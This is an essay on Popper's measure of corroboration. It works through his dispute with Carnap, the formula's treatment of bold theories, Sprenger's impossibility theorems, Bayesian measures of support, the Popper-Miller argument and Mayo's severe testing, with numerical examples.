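Part of the quarrel arose from a translation. Popper introduced the German phrase *Grad der Bewährung* in 1934 for something he argued was not a probability. Carnap translated it as "degree of confirmation" and, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used that phrase for p(h|e). According to *Inductive Logic*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, Carnap held that people could use this probability, calculated on all their relevant evidence, as a fair betting rate.

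In the same book Carnap defined "e confirms h" to mean that e raises the probability of h. Popper's example of the die therefore seemed to show that Carnap's theory contradicted itself, and Popper claimed that the fault lay in its logical foundations and could not easily be repaired. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked with Carnap, answered in 1955 that the criticism was purely verbal. In a review the same year, the mathematician John Kemeny said that Popper and Carnap were trying to define different things. Popper rejected this in *‘Content’ and ‘Degree of Confirmation’* (1955) and in a second reply a year later. He maintained that both were trying to define the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, and that Carnap had confused this with probability.

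Carnap conceded part of the charge in the 1962 preface to his second edition. He distinguished the firmness of a hypothesis, p(h|e), from the increase in firmness that the evidence brings, p(h|e) − p(h). Learning that a die has landed even raises the firmness of "six" by 1/6, to 1/3, and lowers that of "not six" by 1/6, to 2/3. Carnap acknowledged that his first edition had defined "confirms" by the increase in firmness and "degree of confirmation" by the firmness.

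Salmon concludes that Popper noticed the ambiguity but was also misled by it, because he derived his contradiction by using one word in both senses. Salmon is right about Carnap's formal theory, which is consistent and needed only clearer labels. But Popper had already written in 1954 that support measures an increase in probability, and that people confuse measures of increase with the quantities that increase, as they once confused acceleration with velocity. Carnap's measure of the increase is not a probability either, since it can be negative. Popper was therefore right that degree of support is not a probability, but he had not found a contradiction in the foundations of Carnap's theory.

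Part of the disagreement was substantive. Vincent (1963), in *Concerning an Alleged Contradiction*, points out that both men offered their measure as the degree to which it is rational to believe or accept a hypothesis, yet the two measures can rank hypotheses differently. He also complains that neither explained clearly enough what he was trying to measure. For example, in his third note, Popper first says that people may interpret degree of corroboration as the rationality of a belief, but soon afterwards says that it is only the rationality of tentatively accepting h as a well-tested guess, not of believing that h is true.

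Bar-Hillel suggested that a theorist looks for hypotheses with a low initial probability and a high probability given the evidence. Batens replied that adding an alternative to a hypothesis raises its probability given the evidence. If a die has landed on an even number, "six or four" is twice as probable as "six", but less informative. The suggestion also fails for the general laws of physics if their probability is zero on any evidence. For the same reason, Batens rejected Kemeny's remark that the evidence had made Einstein's theory probable enough to accept.

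Batens argued that Carnap's kind of measure is right for engineers, doctors and gamblers, who need to know how certain a hypothesis is. Theorists instead need to know how much the evidence has improved a hypothesis's standing relative to its content. Batens thought Popper's criticism of Carnap was sound for that purpose, but that C was a flawed measure for it too.

Someone who knows that a die has landed on an even number, and who can bet on "six" or "not six" at the same odds, should bet on "not six", even though "not six" has a negative degree of corroboration. Popper did not recommend using C to choose bets. He held that a rational gambler tries to estimate the objective odds, and that any such estimate is a conjecture about the die and the way it is thrown. Tests can corroborate that conjecture, and the gambler then bets according to the estimated odds.

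## Whether the formula rewards bold theories

Popper held that a theory with more content can earn a higher degree of corroboration than a more cautious one. The easiest way to check his formula against this claim is to look at theories that entail the evidence. If h entails e, p(e|h) is 1 and the probability of h and e together is just p(h), so the simpler version of the formula becomes

C(h,e) = [1 − p(e)] / [1 + p(e) − p(h)]

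If two theories entail the same evidence, their scores can differ only because p(h) differs, and the score rises with p(h). The more probable theory, which has less content, therefore always has the higher degree of corroboration. The same is true if two theories make the evidence equally probable without entailing it, as long as they make it more probable than it was before.

### Idle additions and bold ones

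Suppose a test result has a probability of 0.3 and a theory with a probability of 0.2 entails it. The theory's score is 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. If we add an irrelevant claim to the theory, such as that next week's winning lottery number will end in 7, its probability falls to 0.02. It still entails the result, but its score falls to 0.7/1.28, or 0.55. Popper wanted irrelevant additions to lower a theory's score.

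But Popper also held that universal laws have zero probability in an infinite universe. If the original theory is such a law, adding a guess about the lottery leaves its probability at zero, and both versions score 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Popper therefore faces a dilemma. If theories have positive probabilities, the formula gives the bolder of two equally successful theories a lower score. If they have zero probability, it gives a law the same score with or without the guess.

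Popper considered such ties a fault in other people's measures. The logician Charles Hamblin had proposed the logarithm of p(e|h)/p(e) as a degree of confirmation. Popper objected that on this measure a theory that entails the evidence never scores higher than the same theory with an untested addition. He accepted Hamblin's formula only as a measure of explanatory power, for which he thought ties were harmless. Yet he noted that explanatory power and corroboration do not differ for a law with zero probability.

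Condition (viii)(c), the rule that favours the more probable of two hypotheses that entail the same evidence, produces the first half of the dilemma. Popper intended it to penalise idle additions, but it penalises others too, because any addition that rules something out lowers a theory's probability. The law that planets move in circles is the law that they move in ellipses plus the claim that the ellipses are not elongated at all. If astronomers report only that a planet's recorded positions lie on an ellipse, both laws entail the report. The circle law scores lower than the ellipse law, as would the ellipse law combined with a guess about the lottery.

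### The higher ceiling of a bold theory

Popper's defence is that a bold theory can eventually reach a higher score, because the highest attainable score is 1 − p(h). This is 0.8 for a theory with a probability of 0.2 and 0.98 for one with a probability of 0.02. To assess this defence, suppose somebody adds a claim to the original theory that lets it entail a second result, which has a probability of 1/6 and is independent of both the first result and the original theory. Suppose also that the enlarged theory has a probability of 0.02, like the one with the lottery guess, and that tests then produce both results.

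| Theory | Probability | Score on the first result | Score on both results | Highest attainable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original theory | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| With the lottery guess | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| With the claim that entails the second result | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

After the first test, both additions lower the score equally. After the second, the addition that made a successful prediction raises the score to 0.92, which the original theory can never reach. The theory with that addition also leads if all three theories have zero probability, since the scores after both tests are then 0.54, 0.54 and 0.90. The defence therefore succeeds in one respect, because a bold theory can be better corroborated than a cautious one. But the bold theory must first pass a test on which the cautious theory makes no prediction, and until then its extra content either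 lowers its score or makes no difference.

The ceiling matters less for laws, because a hypothesis reaches it only when the evidence entails the hypothesis, and no finite number of reports about copper bars entails that all copper bars expand when heated. But a law with positive probability can get close to its ceiling. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, discuss Jeffreys's proposal to give a law an initial probability of 1/2. If the other half is spread evenly over all the possible proportions of expanding bars, n successful tests raise the law's probability by n/[2(n + 2)]. On the same assumptions, Popper's formula gives the law a score of n/(2n + 3), which is 0.43 after ten successes and approaches the ceiling of 1/2 as n grows.

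The same law with zero probability scores 0.83 after ten successes. It scores less on Jeffreys's assumption because giving the law a probability of 1/2 raises p(e), the probability of the successes, from 1/11 to 6/11. Popper would welcome this result, since a test is less severe if investigators already expect the theory to pass it. But the comparison concerns one law under two assumptions about probability, so it gives no reason to prefer a bolder law to a more cautious one when both have entailed the same results.

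### Agreement with conditional probability

Popper insisted that degree of corroboration is not a probability. But Díez (2011), in *On Popper's strong inductivism (or strongly inconsistent anti-inductivism)*, argues that any measure meeting two of Popper's own conditions is qualitatively indistinguishable from the conditional probability p(h|e) in cases where the theory predicted the evidence.

Parts (b) and (c) of condition (viii) are enough to show that Popper's formula ranks theories that entail the same evidence in the same order as p(h|e) does. If h entails e, then p(h|e) equals p(h)/p(e), which rises as p(h) rises or p(e) falls. Part (c) requires the degree of corroboration to rise with p(h) for given evidence, and part (b) requires it to rise as p(e) falls for a given theory. In the example above, the original theory has a probability of 0.67 after the first result, and the theory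 with the lottery guess has a probability of 0.067.

Probability and degree of corroboration can still rank two cases differently when both the theory and the evidence differ. If we know only that a die landed on a number greater than four, "six" has a probability of 1/2 and a degree of corroboration of 4/7. If we know only that the die did not land on one, "even" has a higher probability, 3/5, but a lower degree of corroboration, 1/8. The rankings can also differ when the theory did not predict the evidence, as Popper's example of "six" and "not six" shows.

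But scientists usually choose between theories by comparing them on the same evidence, so Díez's result covers an important case. Although Popper denied that scientists aim for high probability, his formula favours the more probable of two theories that entail everything observed so far. He could answer that laws have zero probability, so p(h|e) stays at zero while C rises with each new test. That answer is correct, but it leads back to the second half of the dilemma, where adding idle claims to a theory does not lower its corroboration.

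### Whether the formula applies to laws at all

The answer also assumes that the formula gives a definite score to a law with zero probability. Rowbottom (2013), in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)*, argues that the measure is inapplicable if, as Popper thought, laws have zero probability on any evidence people might have. For such a law, the term p(e|h) is 0/0 by the usual definition of conditional probability.

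Rowbottom adds that Popper's definition of testability in terms of content has a similar problem, because every law with zero probability has the same content.

One response is to deny that laws have zero probability. The philosopher Bruce Langtry, who sets out Popper's main argument step by step, remarks that one might have expected Popper to try to avoid its conclusion by questioning the premise that a law's instances are independent of one another.

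Contessa (2006), in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, challenges two of the three assumptions he finds in the argument. Rowbottom (2006), in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws*, answers that Popper does not need so strong a claim. Popper needs only some laws to have zero probability on any finite evidence to show that a hypothesis's logical probability is not its degree of corroboration, and Rowbottom gives an example from Newtonian mechanics.

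Rejecting the argument would make the formula applicable to laws, but it would also bring back the first half of the dilemma, because condition (viii)(c) applies fully to laws with positive probabilities.

### Popper's axioms for probability

Popper had written his 1955 axioms, which take conditional probability as basic, to avoid the value 0/0. In them, the probability of a single statement is its probability given a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Popper Functions* lists six conditions for probabilities of this kind. The most important for the formula is a multiplication rule:

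p(A and B|C) = p(A|B and C) × p(B|C)

If A is the evidence e, and B and C are both the law h, the rule gives p(e and h|h) = p(e|h) × p(h|h). Another condition sets p(h|h) at 1. If h entails e, "e and h" is equivalent to h, so the left side is also 1. Hence p(e|h) is 1. The derivation never divides by p(h), so this holds even when p(h) is 0.

If the law does not entail the evidence and p(h) is zero, the axioms do not generally fix p(e|h), because the multiplication rule reduces to 0 = p(e|h) × 0, which holds for any value. A statistical hypothesis gives the value, since it specifies how probable each result is. For other theories, investigators would have to assume one.

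Whiting's *Applying Popper's Probability* (2014) criticises the system more sharply. The axioms require the probabilities of a statement and its negation, given the same condition, to add up to 1, unless the condition gives every statement a probability of 1, as Whiting shows a contradiction does. He thinks Popper wanted this exception to cover every condition with zero probability, so he adds an axiom saying so and applies it to a point chosen at random on a globe.

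The equator has no area, so the point has zero probability of landing on it. With the added axiom, a point that has landed on the equator has a probability of 1 of lying in the western hemisphere, in the eastern hemisphere, and even on the Arctic Circle. Whiting concludes that Popper's system does not solve the problems for which his supporters recommend it.

These absurd results come from the added axiom, which Popper did not propose and had no reason to want. Under that axiom, the probability that a copper bar fails to expand, given the law that all copper bars expand, would be 1. If that failure had a probability of 1/2 beforehand, the formula would then score the refuted law 1/3 instead of −1. Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, criticises a similar convention, used by some other writers, for the same reason. If every statement has a probability of 1 given a condition with zero probability,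 the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 2.

Popper's probability axioms are consistent. Brickhill and Horsten (2016) report in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* that probabilities of the kind he described exist for every set of possible outcomes, finite or infinite.

*Popper Functions, Uniform Distributions and Infinite Sequences of Heads* (Pruss, 2015) raises a more serious difficulty. It shows that Popper functions often fail to work as intended if they must also respect plausible symmetries. In one two-dimensional example, requiring the probabilities to stay the same under rotation gives every event, even an impossible one, a probability of 1 given any finite set of points. This matters to Popper because he wanted logical probability to depend on logic alone, which gives no reason to treat one location differently from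 another. The difficulty does not affect the simpler result that a law gives a probability of 1 to whatever it entails.

### Comparing laws in finite universes

Popper's axioms therefore answer the objection that p(e|h) has no value, at least for results that a law entails, but they do not restore differences in content between laws with zero probability. To recover these differences, he proposed a "fine structure" of content. If one law has more content than another in every sufficiently large finite universe, he counted it as having more content in an infinite one, even though 1 − p(h) is the same for both. By this rule the circle law has more content than the ellipse law.

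He also suggested measuring a law's content by the number of observations needed to refute it. Any three positions that are not in a straight line lie on some circle, so refuting the circle law takes a fourth. A circle has three adjustable constants and an ellipse has five, and by Popper's count refuting the ellipse law takes six positions. In a 1967 addendum he defined a law's content, relative to a field of application, as one divided by this number. That gives 1/4 for the circle law and 1/6 for the ellipse law.

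This is a reasonable answer to Rowbottom's point about testability, but it does not repair the formula for corroboration, which contains p(h) and nothing about fine structure. If we break ties between laws in the same way, by comparing their degrees of corroboration in large finite universes, the law on its own ranks above the law with the lottery guess, as Popper wanted. But the ellipse law is more probable than the circle law in every finite universe, so it also ranks above the circle law on any evidence that both entail, which brings back the first half of the dilemma.

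### Two impossibility theorems

A better formula may not avoid the dilemma. The philosopher Jan Sprenger had argued for a numerical measure in *From Evidential Support to a Measure of Corroboration*, to help scientists judge how much credit a hypothesis deserves when a statistical test fails to refute it, which is a common outcome. But in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, published in a journal in 2018, Sprenger (2015) uses six conditions to prove that no measure of the kind Popper sought can combine credit for successful predictions with credit for content.

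- Formality: the degree of corroboration depends only on p(e|h), p(e) and p(h). Two scientists who agree on these three numbers must agree on the degree.
- Weak Law of Likelihood: suppose that two hypotheses exclude each other, and that the first makes the evidence at least as probable as the second does. Suppose also that the evidence is no more probable if the first is false than if the second is false. If at least one of these comparisons is unequal, the first hypothesis is better corroborated.
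- Screened-Off Evidence: a result that has nothing to do with the hypothesis or the other evidence leaves the degree unchanged. If a psychologist tests whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognise, a record of the days on which participants came to the laboratory should make no difference.
- Irrelevant Conjunctions: if a hypothesis entails the evidence, adding a claim that is irrelevant to the evidence never raises the degree. The interference pattern in Thomas Young's double-slit experiment supports the wave theory of light. It should not give more support to the wave theory plus the claim that the chicken came before the egg.
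- Weak Informativity: there is at least one case in which two hypotheses raise the probability of the evidence to the same value, and the less probable hypothesis is at least as well corroborated as the other.
- Strong Informativity: there is at least one such case in which the less probable hypothesis is better corroborated.

The last two conditions apply only when neither hypothesis has a probability above 1/2. Sprenger shows that Popper's condition (vii) implies Screened-Off Evidence, and that (viii)(c) implies Irrelevant Conjunctions. Condition (vii) also implies the Weak Law of Likelihood for hypotheses that were equally probable beforehand. The two informativity conditions come from Popper's remarks outside the formula, such as his 1972 statement that the more improbable hypothesis is in many cases preferable.

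The first theorem is that no measure satisfies Formality, the Weak Law of Likelihood and Weak Informativity together. To prove it, suppose that a measure satisfies Formality and Weak Informativity. There are then two hypotheses that make the evidence equally probable, of which the less probable one scores at least as high. By Formality, only the numbers matter, so we can replace these hypotheses with two that have the same numbers and exclude each other. The probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is false is

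p(e|not h) = [p(e) − p(e|h)p(h)] / [1 − p(h)]

When p(e|h) is greater than p(e), the probability of the evidence if h is false falls as p(h) rises. For example, suppose the evidence has a probability of 0.3 and two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.02 both entail it. The evidence then has a probability of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, if the first hypothesis is false, and 0.28/0.98, or 0.286, if the second is false. By the Weak Law of Likelihood, the more probable hypothesis must therefore have the strictly higher score, which contradicts the assumption.

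The proof has a small gap. Two hypotheses with the chosen numbers can exclude each other only if their values of p(e|h)p(h) add up to no more than p(e), and Sprenger does not state this requirement. The example meets it, since 0.2 and 0.02 make 0.22, but hypotheses with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 that both entail evidence with a probability of 0.5 do not. The proof therefore leaves open a measure that favours the less probable hypothesis only when the requirement fails. Such a measure would be of little use to Popper, because competing theories normally exclude each other and he considered all of them very improbable.

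The second theorem is that no measure satisfies Formality, Screened-Off Evidence, Irrelevant Conjunctions and Strong Informativity together. An irrelevant result with a probability of, say, 1/6 multiplies both p(e|h) and p(e) by 1/6. By Screened-Off Evidence, the score stays the same, as the original theory's score of 0.64 did in the table. The score therefore depends only on p(h) and the ratio of p(e) to p(e|h). This means that any case in which two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable has the same scores as a case in which both entail some other evidence. In that second case, the less probable hypothesis may be the more probable one with an irrelevant addition. Under Irrelevant Conjunctions it cannot score higher, so Strong Informativity fails. This theorem damages Popper's position more than the first, because his own conditions imply two of its premises.

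Sprenger sees four ways to respond: rejecting one of the conditions, splitting corroboration into several notions, giving up the search for a measure, or abandoning the framework in which the degree of corroboration depends only on three probabilities.

A follower of Popper would probably choose the first and reject both informativity conditions, which Popper's formula never satisfies. On this view, a theory's content is a reason to test it, and the formula measures only how well it has done in those tests. This fits Popper's remark that the best theory need not be the best-tested one. Sprenger objects that corroboration would then lose what distinguishes it from ordinary evidential support. This is a little too strong, since the ceiling of 1 − p(h) would remain. But that ceiling does not help us choose between two theories that have passed the same tests.

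Splitting evidential support into separate notions has worked. The difference p(h|e) − p(h) measures how much the evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, and the ratio p(e|h)/p(e|not h) measures how well the evidence discriminates between the hypothesis and its negation. Sprenger does not see what similarly interesting notions corroboration could be split into. Popper's theory suggests content and success in tests, but a scientist who measured both would still need a rule for weighing one against the other.

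Sprenger would rather abandon the framework than give up, because scientists must somehow judge hypotheses that have survived their tests. In Popper's formula, p(e) depends on the probability of the evidence averaged over every alternative to the hypothesis. If 53 per cent of a coin's tosses land heads, the score of the hypothesis that the coin is fair depends partly on how probable that result would be if the coin almost always landed heads, although nobody takes that alternative seriously. Sprenger suggests that the degree of corroboration should depend on which rivals are under consideration, perhaps by comparing the hypothesis with the best of them, but he leaves the details to later work.

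## Bayesian support and severe testing as rival measures

Bayesians treat probabilities as rational degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. They measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis by how much it raises the hypothesis's probability. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo instead asks how likely a test was to show that the hypothesis is false if it were false. Each approach develops one part of Popper's idea of corroboration.

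### Four measures of support

Bayesians use Bayes's theorem, p(h|e) = p(h) × p(e|h)/p(e), to calculate the probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e. They agree that e supports h if p(h|e) is greater than p(h), but they have proposed several measures of how strongly. Suppose again that h is "six" and e is the information that a fair die has landed on an even number.

- The difference measure, p(h|e) − p(h), is what Carnap called the increase in firmness. Here it is 1/6.
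- The ratio measure, p(h|e)/p(h), is 2. By Bayes's theorem it equals p(e|h)/p(e).
- The likelihood ratio, p(e|h)/p(e|not h), is 1 divided by 2/5, or 2.5. It is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds on h, which here rise from 1:5 to 1:2.
- The measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952 is [p(e|h) − p(e|not h)] / [p(e|h) + p(e|not h)]. Here it is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43.

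Neutral evidence scores 1 on the ratio measure and the likelihood ratio, and 0 on the others. The table compares the four measures with Popper's C, again assuming that rain has probability 1/2 and is independent of the die.

| Hypothesis, given "even" | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny and Oppenheim | Popper's C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.17 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Six, and rain tomorrow | 0.08 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
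| Not six | −0.17 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.43 | −0.18 |

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio, because it equals (L − 1)/(L + 1), where L is the likelihood ratio. Popper's explanatory power, E, ranks them in the same order as the ratio measure, R, because it equals (R − 1)/(R + 1). The ratio measure is the only one in the table that does not lower the score of "six" when somebody adds a guess about the rain.

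In 1960 the statistician I. J. Good sharpened Popper's conditions and found that a measure of explanatory power can meet them only if it rises and falls with the ratio measure, so Popper's E was correct apart from the choice of scale. Several measures of corroboration qualify, including the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which Good called weight of evidence. It is essentially the only one if the formula may not explicitly contain the probability of a hypothesis. In a later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, Good described the topic as almost as important as probability itself. But weight of evidence does not meet Popper's original demand that corroboration never exceed 1 − p(h). If the evidence is h itself, p(e|not h) is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite, however little h rules out.

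The philosopher Peter Milne argued in 1996 that the logarithm of the ratio measure is the one true measure of support. Among other things, he required support to build up step by step as results come in. For example, learning that a die landed on an even number doubles the probability of "six", from 1/6 to 1/3. Learning that it also did not land on two multiplies that by 1.5, to 1/2. The two factors multiply to 3, so their logarithms add up to the logarithm of 3. Milne also required evidence to support two hypotheses equally if both make the evidence equally probable.

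Milne's case depends mainly on this last requirement, because the difference measure and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meet all his others. Popper would have rejected the requirement because it makes "six" tie with "six, and rain tomorrow". He had already dismissed Hamblin's measure, which is the same as Milne's, for producing such ties.

### Whether Popper's formula is Bayesian

Kuipers (1999) argues in *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences* that Popper's corroboration measure C is itself Bayesian. He calls a theory of confirmation Bayesian if it assigns hypotheses prior probabilities, and C contains the prior p(h). He then classifies measures by whether they are inclusive, meaning that evidence can support a hypothesis with zero prior probability, and whether they are pure, meaning that equally successful hypotheses get the same score whatever their prior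 probabilities.

The ratio measure p(e|h)/p(e) is both inclusive and pure, while the difference measure is neither. Popper's C is inclusive but not pure, since it favours the more probable of two equally successful hypotheses. Kuipers adds that Popper's informal remarks can suggest the opposite preference, but that in 1983 Popper acknowledged that corroboration resembles probability in this respect. When p(h) is zero, C equals Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure.

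Kuipers's definition of "Bayesian" is broad. Popper used p(h) to measure content, not belief, and did not want anyone to choose a theory for its high p(h|e). But the resemblance between his formula and Bayesian measures weakens one of his objections to Bayesians. If two hypotheses entail the same evidence, the one that was more probable beforehand remains more probable. As Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) relate in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, Popper called this result "shattering", because favourable evidence can then never change anyone's preference between the two. But his own formula also ranks the initially more probable hypothesis higher.

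Kuipers also suggests how scientists could accept a law with zero probability, which no amount of evidence can make probable. They choose a small number, such as 0.01, and accept the law once the ratio p(e|h)/p(e) reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, which would raise a hypothesis from a probability of 0.01 to 0.99. If all proportions of expanding copper bars are equally likely beforehand, the ratio after n successes is n + 1, so 98 successes would be enough to accept the law that copper bars expand. However, the rule does not distinguish between theories that entail the same evidence, so the law combined with a guess about the lottery would also be accepted after 98 successes.

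### Popper and Miller's argument against inductive support

Popper had argued for more than fifty years that induction is impossible when he and David Miller published a further argument in *Nature*, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983). They accept that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis, but deny that any of the increase is inductive.

Their proof divides any hypothesis h into two parts, "h or e" and "h or not e", which together are equivalent to h. If h is "six" and e is "even", the first part is "six or even", which amounts to "even", and the second is "six or odd".

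| Statement | Probability before | Probability after "even" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or even | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Six or odd | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Six | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |

The changes in the two parts always add up to the change in h. The change in "h or not e" is also never positive. This statement is false only if e is true and h is false, so its probability beforehand is 1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e)). Once we know e, it is true exactly when h is true, so its probability is p(h|e). The probability has therefore fallen by

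(1 − p(h|e)) × (1 − p(e))

For the die this is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. The fall is zero only if e was already certain or makes h certain.

The evidence entails "h or e", so Popper and Miller consider the rise in its probability purely deductive. They take "h or not e" to be the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, because it is the weakest statement that yields h when added to e. Evidence lowers the probability of this part unless one of the two exceptions holds, so they conclude that no support is inductive. They call the result "completely devastating" to the inductive interpretation of probability.

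The mathematics is correct, and the dispute concerns its interpretation. The main reply is that "h or not e" does not contain everything that h says beyond e. Suppose e is "the first copper bar expands" and h is "the second copper bar expands". Then h goes beyond e, since it concerns a different bar. Yet h does not follow from "the second bar expands or the first does not" alone, or from "at least one of the bars expands" alone, but only from the two together. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* identifies the argument's weak point as the claim that "h or not e" is the part of h that goes beyond e, and quotes a 1994 verdict that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" that claim.

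The two assumptions about copper bars from the debate over repeated tests show the problem. If all proportions of expanding bars are equally likely beforehand, one success raises the probability that the second bar will expand from 1/2 to 2/3, which is plainly learning from experience. The probability that at least one bar expands rises by 1/3, while the probability of Popper and Miller's other part, which supposedly isolates induction, falls by 1/6. If the bars are independent, we learn nothing about the second bar from the first, and the first probability rises by 1/4 while the other falls by 1/4. Because the supposedly inductive part falls in both cases, its fall cannot show that nobody has learned anything about the second bar.

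The other part is no better as a measure of deductive support. Learning that the die landed on an even number refutes "five" but raises the probability of "five or even" from 2/3 to 1. If every such rise counts as deductive support for the hypothesis, evidence can deductively support a hypothesis it refutes. *On the alleged impossibility of inductive probability*, a 1988 reply, makes a related distinction between purely deductive support and support for a hypothesis that the evidence happens to entail.

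In their 1987 reply to critics, Popper and Miller admitted that some consequences of h follow from neither part alone, but said the critics had not shown that evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with which it shares no consequences. They also challenged believers in induction to say what else the part beyond the evidence could be. Intellectual Mathematics criticises this reply as evasive, because the proof depends on Popper and Miller's own account of that part. The demand for no shared consequences is also too strict. The two statements about the copper bars, for example, both imply "Some bar expands". Two statements share no consequences only if at least one of them must be true. In that case h is true whenever e is false, so learning e can only lower the probability of h.

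Kuipers isolates induction better by distinguishing two causes of support. Learning that a raven is black or white supports the hypothesis that it is black or red because the two statements overlap. Learning that one raven is black supports the hypothesis that the next one is black only if the chosen probabilities favour extrapolating from one raven to another. Popper and Miller were therefore right that the rules of probability alone do not justify induction, as the independent bars show. But they did not show that Bayesians who start from other probabilities fail to learn inductively.

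### Mayo's account of severity

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two requirements for data to count as evidence for a hypothesis. The hypothesis must agree with the data, and there must be a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. That probability is the severity with which the hypothesis passes the test.

Suppose researchers test whether a drug has any benefit. They observe an average benefit of 0.5 units with a standard error of 1, which measures how far such averages typically stray from the true average benefit by chance. A drug with no benefit would produce an average at least this high about 31 per cent of the time, so the researchers cannot reject the hypothesis that the drug does nothing. This does not show that the drug does nothing, but they can use severity to judge how large a benefit they can rule out.

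The claim that the mean is below 2 passes with a severity of 0.93. If the mean were exactly 2, the observed average would lie 1.5 standard errors below it, and the researchers would have seen a higher average 93 per cent of the time. If the mean were larger, a higher average would be even more probable. The claim that the mean is below 1 has a severity of 0.69, because the observed average is half a standard error below 1. With the same average from sixteen times as many patients, the standard error would be 0.25 and the severity of this second claim would rise to 0.98.

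Mayo takes these figures to describe how well the test could detect an error, not how probable the claims are. A Bayesian who started by treating all values of the mean as equally likely would calculate the same numbers but interpret them as degrees of belief. The difference matters when the researchers' procedure changes but the data do not.

For example, suppose a drug has no benefit, and researchers search twenty separate subgroups of patients for a result that chance would produce only 5 per cent of the time. They have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one such result. If they report only that subgroup, the data may fit their hypothesis well, but the hypothesis has not passed a severe test. Popper demanded sincere attempts at refutation for a similar reason, but Mayo's requirement is easier to apply, because a procedure's error rate does not depend on anyone's motives.

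Mayo says that "severely tested" corresponds to Popper's "corroborated", and that severity measures how thoroughly researchers have probed a claim, not how probable it is. She also agrees with him that scientists learn through conjecture and refutation. But she says that he never worked out severity adequately, that his proposals shifted over the years, and that he did not develop it for statistics. She considers almost all refutation in practice to be statistical, and she does not think a sincere effort to refute a claim is enough to make a test severe. She also holds that data can warrant a claim that has passed a severe test, whereas Popper held that good test results give no positive reason to believe a theory.

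Severity does not favour content in the way Popper wanted. The claim that the mean is below 1 rules out more than the claim that it is below 2, but it passes the same test less severely. Severity does handle irrelevant additions well. If someone adds a guess about the lottery to a well-tested claim, the combination does not pass severely, because the test had no chance of exposing an error in the guess.

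The same reasoning makes it hard for a whole theory to pass severely, because a test of one prediction leaves many other ways the theory could be false. Mayo accepts this, and holds that scientists at any stage have severe evidence for only limited parts of a theory. She treats the eclipse observations of 1919 as a test of whether starlight bends by more than the Newtonian 0.87 seconds of arc. Astronomers then had to refute, one by one, several explanations that would have saved Newton's theory, and they had no precise estimate of the bending until radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. Mayo's account describes the eclipse results reasonably well, but it gives a theorist no overall ranking of Einstein's theory and its rivals.

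### Severity within Bayesian statistics

Many Bayesians deny that severity matters once the data are known. They hold that all the evidence is in the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the observed data, usually summarised as a Bayes factor, which is p(e|h) divided by the probability of e under a rival hypothesis. *Error and Inference* (2011), a review of a book on Mayo's approach, finds no reason why a Bayes factor would serve her purpose less well than a significance test.

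Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) take a more accommodating view in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They agree that severity matters but treat it as a property of the chosen hypotheses and the experiment's design. For them, a test is severe if it can be expected to yield strong evidence one way or the other, which is more likely when the hypotheses make specific and sharply different predictions.

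Their example is an imaginary trial of two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate below 50 per cent for treatment A and above 50 per cent for treatment B. A specific hypothesis puts it at 20 to 30 per cent for A and 70 to 80 per cent for B. They compare each hypothesis with a model in which all success rates are equally likely, and suppose that a quarter of patients recover on A and three quarters on B.

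| Patients on each treatment | Bayes factor for the vague hypothesis | Bayes factor for the specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.64 | 4.37 |
| 20 | 3.89 | 16.53 |

Results from eight patients support the specific hypothesis more strongly than results from forty support the vague one. The vague hypothesis allows a quarter of all combinations of success rates, so its Bayes factor can never exceed 4, while the limit for the specific one is 100. The Bayes factor thus rewards boldness, as Popper wanted, but only when the bolder hypothesis makes the observed results more probable. If two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the Bayes factor between them is 1 and the bolder one gets no extra support. This reward for boldness is therefore compatible with Sprenger's impossibility theorems.

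Van Dongen and his co-authors also object that Mayo's severity measure does not take the context of a test into account. In one of her examples, a water plant normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and a temperature of 153 or more is an emergency. Inspectors observe an average of 152 with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the mean exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The critics point out that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, although 152 would then be alarming.

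Mayo replies that such a reading would first make inspectors suspect their instruments, and that a rule for inferring a mean of 153 from this result would be wrong 84 per cent of the time. Her argument is stronger, because an average of 152 is poor evidence that the mean exceeds 153, whatever the usual temperature. Whether to shut down the plant is a separate question, because it also depends on the consequences of a mistake.

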